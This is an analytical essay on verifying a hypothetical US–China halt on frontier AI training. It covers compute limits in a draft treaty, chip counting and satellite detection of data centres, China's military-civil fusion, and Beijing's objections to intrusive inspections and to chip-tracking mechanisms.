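# Verifying an AI halt between the United States and China: sovereignty, intrusiveness and what each side could accept

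## What a halt would ask the two governments to check

An AI halt is an agreed stop to the training and research that would produce more capable general AI. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as software for medical diagnosis. Verification is how one party establishes whether another is keeping the agreement.

A halt would have to bind the United States and China first, because their companies do most frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

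A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the full text of an example treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely. MIRI's members expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, and the drafters think learning to build it safely could take decades. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share their forecast, because it gives the numbers a verifier needs for things that most calls for a halt leave vague.

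### The limits in the draft treaty

AI models run on specialised chips that do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total FLOP used to make a model is a measure of the computing it required. Developers link many chips with fast cables into a cluster, usually inside a data centre. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, at first by having it predict huge quantities of text. In post-training, developers train the resulting model further to follow instructions, reason through problems or carry out tasks. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. The same chips can do all of this, which is a large part of the verification problem, because a building that serves customers looks the same from the street as one that trains a successor model.

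Scher and colleagues set two limits on training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty's articles, as it stood in August 2026, gives the same two figures and adds a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is presumably lower because many existing models already exceed the general limit, and a modest amount of further training could make a strong model stronger. States would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many.

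A rough calculation relates the cluster rule to the training limits. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real run might achieve half that.

| Computing used | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about two weeks |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two weeks to about four years |
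| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | About five months or more |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | About four years or more |

The cluster rule therefore has gaps, since a laboratory small enough to fall outside it could reach the monitored band in about two weeks and exceed the post-training limit within six months. The rule still makes a run of 10^24 FLOP impractically slow outside the monitored sites, unless many small clusters train one model together. The draft restricts research into that kind of distributed training.

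These limits are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. By 2025 developers had already trained some 30 models with more than 10^25. A halt on these terms would therefore forbid companies to repeat training runs they finished long ago, as well as larger ones. The drafters chose low figures because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more capability from the same FLOP each year, which makes a fixed limit less strict over time, so the draft allows a technical body to revise the figures. The drafters judged in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they warned that further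 advances could weaken it, and more than a year of fast progress has followed.

Limits on computing do not stop people from finding better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research on general-purpose training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the computing needed, on more efficient AI chips, and on anything that would undermine verification. It does not restrict medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation.

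An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. A training run in the monitored band would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Parties could request short-notice "challenge" inspections and could leave with twelve months' notice. As a last resort, they could use narrowly targeted force against a facility developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their treaty and that verification might leak sensitive information.

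### Four questions

Leaving research aside, the verifier's task comes down to four questions:

1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. What are they computing?
4. Is anything hidden?

Under the draft, the two governments would count chips through the supply chain, which runs through a few companies and factories, and locate them through reporting duties, intelligence and the move to monitored facilities. Inspectors with continuing physical access would check what the chips compute until engineers can build tamper-resistant mechanisms into them. The inspectors would first have to distinguish inference on existing models, which stays legal, from training new ones.

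Whether anything is hidden depends on all the other answers. A covert programme is AI development that breaks the halt at sites or on chips the state has not declared. The most chips it could have is the number ever made, minus those that inspectors have found and those that owners have verifiably destroyed. If a country owns a million H100-equivalents and the other side's count is off by one per cent, ten thousand chips could be missing. Running at half speed, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. No realistic count will be accurate enough to rule that out alone, so Scher and colleagues add power-consumption monitoring, national intelligence and whistleblowers. Research needs few chips or none, so for that they rely almost entirely on interviews and whistleblowers.

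The two governments disagree about how far such checking may go. Washington wants broad access because it fears that civil-military fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, firms and infrastructure between civilian and military users, could shelter a covert programme. A verifier who sees only the sites that Beijing chooses to list cannot dispel that fear. Beijing wants to limit intrusiveness, meaning how much a measure lets the other side see, enter or control beyond the fact it is checking. It objects to inspections that would expose military capabilities and to monitoring that runs on chips the United States controls. Each government also shares some of the other's concerns. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, close cooperation between Washington and the leading American laboratories can strengthen Beijing's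 belief that those laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. And when Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, people in Washington easily take this as a demand for sensitive American technology.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to a halt. They have talked about AI on and off since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva for a first intergovernmental dialogue. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

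The two governments got a little further in September, when Xi visited Washington. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The article also quotes Trump's post on the morning of the summit, in which he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, printed alongside the Chinese in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but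 uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

Neither passage mentions verification, inspection or any limit on training. Berkowitz (2026) also noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. Verification did come up that week, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept and then build systems for governments to verify one another's commitments.

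Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for an hour, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump told NBC that both men thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase is Trump's description of the conversation, and no joint text defines it. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

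The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached a more definite agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) stresses in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it fully and still train any model they liked.

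MIRI's summary describes a possible path to a treaty, in stages that progress so far can be judged against. The two governments first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, track chips at home and begin research on verification. They then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose some facts about their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. They negotiate verifiable limits and test verification methods together only after those steps. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, without the disclosures or the warnings about training runs. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and that narrower cooperation on the worst risks had a chance, and nothing since then contradicts him. Trump and Xi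 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Expertise and authority

According to the Asia Society briefing, neither government has a single body with both the technical expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on what it finds. This obstacle would remain even if both leaders found the political will for a halt, which they now lack.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office under the Commerce Department, has the most expertise. It tests models from the leading companies under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director have far more influence in government, but they work on intelligence and cyber security. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has run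 classified evaluations of Anthropic's models since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

China divides the work among even more bodies. Separate agencies handle online content, industrial policy, economic planning, policing and state security, and the armed forces track commercial AI through their own channel. China's closest equivalent to an American-style testing centre, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not itself test models. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international AI talks but lacks the rank and budget to direct the planning, internet and police agencies or the army.

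The Asia Society treats this division of authority as one constraint among several and does not claim it outweighs mistrust. Its analysis is also about testing models, and a halt would require some different skills, such as counting chips and inspecting data centres. But the division matters at least as much for a halt. A Chinese diplomat who agreed to admit inspectors to a military computing site would need the army's cooperation. If an American diplomat promised access to a company's data centre, the government's best technical office would have no power to compel the company to grant it.

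## What Washington needs: confidence that no covert Chinese programme exists

Under a halt, American companies would have to stop training, and officials in Washington would have to trust that no Chinese laboratory was continuing in secret. Any two rivals would have this problem. China's policy of civil-military fusion makes it harder, because American officials believe that Beijing can call on almost any Chinese company, university or data centre for military work.

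### How fusion works

Chinese leaders have been trying to join their civilian and defence industries for almost fifty years. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, date the first version of the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the name "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and from then on the policy was meant to move technology to the armed forces too. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later took charge of the commission that carries it out, according to the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025). Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public. The Pentagon thinks a broader programme has absorbed the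 policy, and McFaul and colleagues see no change in its aims.

Many of the tools are ordinary industrial policy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, finds civilian partners through conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks, and procurement reforms have made it easier for private firms to bid for military contracts. Others are compulsory. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. In the Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, Ha (2026) judged that China is likely getting better at mobilising civilian resources for military purposes.

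All this makes a civilian data centre hard to tell from a military one. Both contain the same kinds of chips and need the same power and cooling, and knowing that a private cloud company owns a building doesn't tell an analyst whether the army is a customer. A training run above the limit breaks the halt whoever orders it, but military use matters when Beijing draws up its list of declared sites. Beijing could leave out a data centre on the grounds that the army uses part of it, and Washington could not easily tell whether it was protecting a genuine military secret or making an excuse.

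### The American case

According to the Department of War, the PLA uses military-civil fusion to ensure that China's academic and commercial AI researchers give "robust, continuous support" to military projects. Since 2020, the State Department has described fusion as a drive to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. The Commerce Department acts on the same view through its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. In December 2022, the department added a Nanjing institute belonging to a state electronics group to the list, and American officials cited the institute's part in developing and acquiring AI chips for military modernisation.

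The Pentagon also reports that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series chips, the family that includes the H100. It says Huawei used shell companies to buy roughly two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These were commercial firms coping with export controls, so neither case is evidence of a secret military programme. But the Huawei purchase shows that intermediaries can disguise a very large order.

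More recent evidence concerns the PLA's use of commercial models. A November 2026 report by two House committees cited procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August, but nobody outside knows what they discussed. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train AI for defence.

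Nearly all of this would be legal under a halt, because a halt leaves existing models in use. Buying servers to run Qwen makes the army a customer of the civilian laboratories, and none of these reports describes the PLA training a frontier model of its own. But the reports do show that the army and the laboratories already have working relationships, which a covert programme could use.

### What the contracts show

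The most systematic public evidence on military-civil fusion in AI comes from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. About 1,560 organisations had won at least one. The researchers sorted the 338 that had won two or more into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

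Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Universities without a strong military identity also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

Those figures support Washington's view that the army's AI suppliers now extend well into civilian life. Other figures in the study suggest that fusion is patchy and that Washington overstates it. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Contracts for state-owned enterprises averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. McFaul and colleagues call the procurement reforms a mixed success and say that newcomers still face high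 barriers. They can't tell whether the policy caused the new firms' success or whether China's technology sector just grew. The Pentagon complains in the same annual report that state firms dominate the defence sector and have little incentive to become efficient. Fusion is also less peculiar to China than American officials sometimes imply, since Hu's government studied how the United States combines military and civilian capabilities before designing its own version.

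The data exclude classified contracts, so they almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, but they also count drones, virtual reality and logistics software as AI. Some of the "nontraditional" firms probably have informal ties to the state. The 2,090 awards that gave a price totalled $535.5 million over two years. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, that would buy about 17,000 H100s if the PLA had spent all of it on them. No large training programme is therefore visible in the public contracts, though a secret programme would be unlikely to appear there.

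Critics fault Washington's approach as either too blunt or too weak. Bresnick, a CSET researcher, warned in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* of "momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy", when the alternatives include preserving limited cooperation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish think tank, wants tougher action against military-civil fusion. It points out that the Pentagon described the PLA as reliant on American AI chips but did not mention the administration's decision to sell high-end Nvidia chips to Beijing.

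How thoroughly military-civil fusion has spread through China's economy matters a great deal for export controls but less for a halt. A covert programme would need only one capable laboratory, enough chips and an order from the top, and patchy fusion could supply those. Even complete fusion wouldn't show that anyone had given the order.

Outside observers can't easily establish whether China has a covert AI programme. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a huge military complex near the capital might hide a campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a programme would conceal the evidence. On that reasoning, no search could reassure Washington. It would be more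 useful to ask how big a programme would have to be to matter, and whether anyone would notice one of that size.

### How big a covert programme would have to be

If a competent team uses 40 per cent of an H100's capacity, the chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server, networking and cooling.

| H100s | Price in 2025 | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
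|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 22 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 MW | 7 hours | 290 days |

These are times for one successful run. A real programme would also need chips for experiments and for runs that fail.

A violator with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. To reach 10^27, a violator with 100,000 chips would need most of a year, and one with 1,000 chips would need decades.

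However, models that anyone can download already exceed the lowest of these limits, so a programme could break it without building anything dangerous. Washington has more to fear from a team that starts with an existing frontier model and improves it. With 1,000 chips, such a team would pass the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about three days. A covert programme that skips the compute-heavy first stage of training could therefore matter at a far smaller size than the right-hand column suggests.

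### What outsiders would notice

National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence. Washington can use them without Beijing's permission, so they are the natural starting point for checking China. How much they reveal depends heavily on the size of the site.

A site with 100,000 H100s would draw as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes. It would need heavy grid connections and a large cooling plant, and satellites would probably pass over it many times during construction. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think hiding such a site would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

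Their estimates for smaller sites are the most detailed in public. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which their estimates equate with 10,000 H100s (at 1.4 kW a chip, it would be nearer 7,000). Such a site can be identified by its cooling, because the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. At 1,000 chips, the site can use air-cooled units of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

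The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and note that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They first assume that nobody is trying to hide, but once they allow for concealment, they can't exclude a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

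Electricity records might also help reveal a covert programme, because AI training draws a high, steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a 1 MW load would not stand out among thousands of ordinary data centres. Washington would also need Chinese utilities to share their records. Without that cooperation, it could only look at power lines and substations from above.

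Procurement records and other public documents have revealed more than one might expect. The CSET study drew entirely on notices that the PLA itself published, and Strider, a company that sells open-source intelligence, says it has identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them operating. Coverage is uneven, though. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents, had located the facilities housing only about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's tracking of very large data centres concentrates on the United States. Beijing could also stop publishing any records that proved too useful.

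Even a successful search may establish only that a building exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that a state acting alone can learn in broad terms what another is investing in computing and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are doing.

An intelligence agency may not want to disclose what it finds. The public first learned of a new field of missile silos in China from commercial satellite images, not from an American announcement. According to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, Washington may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid domestic pressure to escalate. The same problem would arise under a halt whenever the best evidence of cheating was secret. American officials might be convinced that China was cheating but have no evidence they could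 show Beijing.

### People who might talk

Small sites that satellites miss still need staff, who could report them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement to them. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start early, but the RAND paper rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

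The more people who know about a covert programme, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each insider has a one-in-200 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it is then about 22 per cent with 50 insiders and about 92 per cent with 500. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and independence is too generous an assumption for China, where the state could choose reliable people, watch them and threaten their families. Still, the calculation suggests that whistleblowers work best against large programmes, which satellites are also most likely to find. Covert teams can also be smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

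Defectors have similar limits but can bring documents and equipment details that an agency can check by other means. A treaty could help either group by promising them protection and giving them a safe way to report, but someone inside a Chinese military laboratory would first need a way out of the country.

### A shrinking target

Better algorithms and more efficient chips weaken these methods further. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Satellites can easily find a project of the original size but would probably miss one that needs only 1,200 chips. More efficient chips also shrink the building and its power supply. A halt that restricted research would slow both trends, but a covert programme could do its own research.

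The second trend is distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model over ordinary long-distance connections. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would together draw the same 140 MW as one giant campus, but no single site would stand out. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, and so conclude that verification has to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would instead put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory, because the supply chain is narrow and spreading chips across sites does not change how many there are. Using many sites also makes things harder for the violator, since each one needs equipment, a network connection and people who know something about it.

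How much Washington must ask of Beijing depends on where the two governments set the limit. If they banned only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, American intelligence could probably find most violations alone for the first few years, unless the violator dispersed its chips or started from an existing model. A ban at 10^24 would leave a wider margin of safety as algorithms improve. But 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could break that ban in a month, and national technical means can't be relied on to find them in that time. Washington would therefore need chip records and access inside China.

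## What Beijing objects to: exposed military capabilities and dependence on US technology

The Chinese government does not appear to have published a position on how to verify limits on AI development, so outsiders have to infer its objections from its statements on nuclear weapons, cyberspace and American chips. Chinese scholars write about AI verification more directly, but they do not speak for the state.

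The closest thing to an official text is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025. It was the government's first on arms control since 2005 (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). Its passage on military AI calls for human control of weapons and a broad international framework, denies that China is in an AI arms race, and does not propose inspections. Beijing has also not publicly set out a clear agenda for its AI dialogue with Washington, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University and has no obvious reason to overstate this.

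Beijing fears military exposure and American-controlled chips. It also worries that verification could lock in the American lead or help to enforce export controls. These worries need different remedies, so they should not be treated as a general attachment to sovereignty. Some of them would remain even if Western designers made the concessions they usually offer.

### Why transparency costs the weaker side more

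The argument comes from nuclear strategy. Chinese arms-control scholars such as Li Bin have long argued that a small nuclear force depends on the enemy's uncertainty about it. Suppose one country has 100 missiles and another has 1,000, and an attacker can find and destroy 90 per cent of either force. The first country keeps 10 missiles and the second keeps 100. If better information raises the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, the first keeps only one, while the second keeps 10 and can probably still deter an attack.

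Official policy is consistent with this reasoning but does not state it. According to the State Council Information Office, each country should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily, in line with its own conditions, and openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. Beijing explains its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first but does not publish how many it has. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts before the others join. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called the verification of nuclear disarmament "notably complex and sensitive".

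China has held to this position under pressure. When the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms talks with Russia in 2020, the senior arms-control official Fu Cong replied that China would be happy to take part once the United States reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level. In July 2024 Beijing suspended its own arms-control talks with Washington in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The second episode is at least as important for designing verification, because inspections that need Beijing's continuing consent could stop over a dispute unrelated to AI.

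The argument is weaker for data centres than for missiles, because data centres can't move and satellites already find most of the large ones. Inspectors would mainly reveal which buildings serve the army, how much computing power it has and where the power and cooling equipment is vulnerable. They might also discover that Chinese military AI is worse than Washington supposes, which Beijing would presumably want to keep secret.

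The treaty drafted at MIRI makes this worry more reasonable, because a list of declared sites would also serve as a list of targets. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes measures against a state that races for superintelligence, escalating from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware.

### The *Yinhe* and the test-ban talks

In July 1993 American officials told Beijing that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Persian Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks because it could not get into port. The two governments agreed to a search at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi officials inspected the ship with advice from American experts. They found none of the chemicals. Beijing demanded an apology and compensation, and Washington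 refused both, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

American officials could conclude from the *Yinhe* case that an inspection settled the matter. Beijing saw a false accusation delay a Chinese ship for weeks, with no penalty for the accuser. Both views are fair. A halt with challenge inspections would need some penalty for careless or malicious requests, or Beijing will cite the *Yinhe* whenever Washington requests an inspection.

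The search ended in early September 1993. On 5 October, China promised to help conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 (Zou, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, 1998). China had carried out fewer tests than any of the other four recognised nuclear powers and wanted to continue testing during the talks, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty combines a worldwide network of sensors with on-site inspections of suspicious events. The United States and China disagreed over two inspection rules that bear directly on a halt. The United States wanted governments to be able to request an inspection based on information from national technical means. China objected that only a few rich countries had such means and could use them selectively. The final text allows technical information that a state has gathered lawfully,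 but not reports from spies. The United States also wanted a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to be enough to approve an inspection, while China insisted on two-thirds. They settled on 30 votes. When it signed the treaty in 1996, China declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence, to infringe its sovereignty.

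The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that the parties to an AI agreement pool national technical means with whistleblowers' reports, offer whistleblowers asylum, and launch challenge inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern arising. In 1996 China resisted much of this for a treaty that concerned one test site in a desert. Washington has good reason to want these tools, since satellites may miss a small covert programme. This dispute looks more likely than any other in China's negotiating record to return unchanged.

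### Inspections China has accepted

China has nevertheless accepted many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors to chemical plants that member states have declared. According to the State Council Information Office, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. China signed the convention in January 1993, six months before the *Yinhe* affair began, and ratified it four years later, so the affair did not turn Beijing against inspections in general.

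China has also taken some steps to support the test ban, though slowly, and like the United States it has not ratified the treaty. Its first monitoring station received international certification in December 2016, twenty years after China signed, and it now has six certified stations. China was also the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to complete the legal steps for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information or access, as China Daily (2002) reported. These powers choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, so coming first was not very demanding. No inspection system exists for biological weapons, and the white paper supports creating a binding one.

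These cases have features a halt would lack. China had already renounced chemical weapons, so a visit to a fertiliser plant put no current military programme at risk. Many of the other 193 chemical inspections probably concerned weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Beijing wants the world to see. The inspectors also worked for international organisations under rules that applied to everyone. The draft treaty would instead begin with Americans and Chinese inspecting each other. The white paper also rejects attempts to replace the United Nations as the place for arms control.

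US export-control checks are one precedent, though an awkward one, for allowing American officials onto Chinese premises. Since 2004 China's commerce ministry has hosted visits by American officers who check that Chinese buyers are using sensitive goods as they promised. The ministry has often delayed the visits, but the US Commerce Department has removed Chinese companies from one of its trade lists after successful ones. Beijing can evidently tolerate a bilateral check at a commercial site when its own officials escort the visitors and the company benefits.

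Reciprocal inspections would only partly address China's objection to exposing its military capabilities. They would remove the humiliation of a one-sided search, and China might even learn more from them than the United States would, since the United States already has more satellites and other sources. But if the Chinese military is weaker, equal access would still leave it more exposed in a war. Using Chinese-made instruments would let China control what inspectors record, but not what they see. The objection is therefore probably manageable at commercial data centres, given the inspections China already accepts at chemical plants. It would remain at sites the military uses, and because of civil-military fusion, outsiders don't know how many of those there are.

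### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 as a less powerful chip that it could sell in China under American export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned the sales in spring 2025 and reversed itself that summer. By then, members of Congress had introduced the Chips Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to confirm their location. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring the same idea.

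On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors that let manufacturers control them remotely, and it suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risks of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 chip and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), mentioned the American calls for "tracking and location" features and cited unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

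Nvidia told the Associated Press the same day that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). It repeated this to the state-run China Daily the next day (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*).

The regulator's notice gave no evidence of an actual backdoor and relied instead on what American politicians wanted and what experts thought possible. But the suspicion has some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed American intelligence staff opening shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance devices before delivery. A denial from Nvidia couldn't settle much, because a company can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden.

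A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Over the following weeks, the authorities applied pressure through notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work.

The dispute then moved to a better chip, the H200. US rules issued in January 2026 allowed sales to China if the US government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. The stopover heightened Chinese fears of tampering, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. Each H200 is about equal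 to an H100 for training. Nvidia had not delivered any when the article appeared on 25 May. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. According to the Fudan article, US licensing conditions were more to blame, and China is likely to avoid building critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure.

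It is unclear how much of this was about security. Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers, which supplied over 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and a security warning about American chips can help it find them. Pride was also involved, after American officials publicly described the H20 as far from their best chip. China had used the same kind of power in 2023, when its regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a security review and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. The motives are hard to separate, but the distinction may not matter to a verification designer, because Chinese companies went without chips they wanted in any case.

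Relying on American chips to verify a halt would make the problem worse. An on-chip mechanism that reports a chip's location or limits its use is very close to what the Chinese regulator means by a backdoor, and Nvidia has assured Beijing that its chips give nobody that kind of control. Nvidia would have to build such a mechanism and ask China to accept it.

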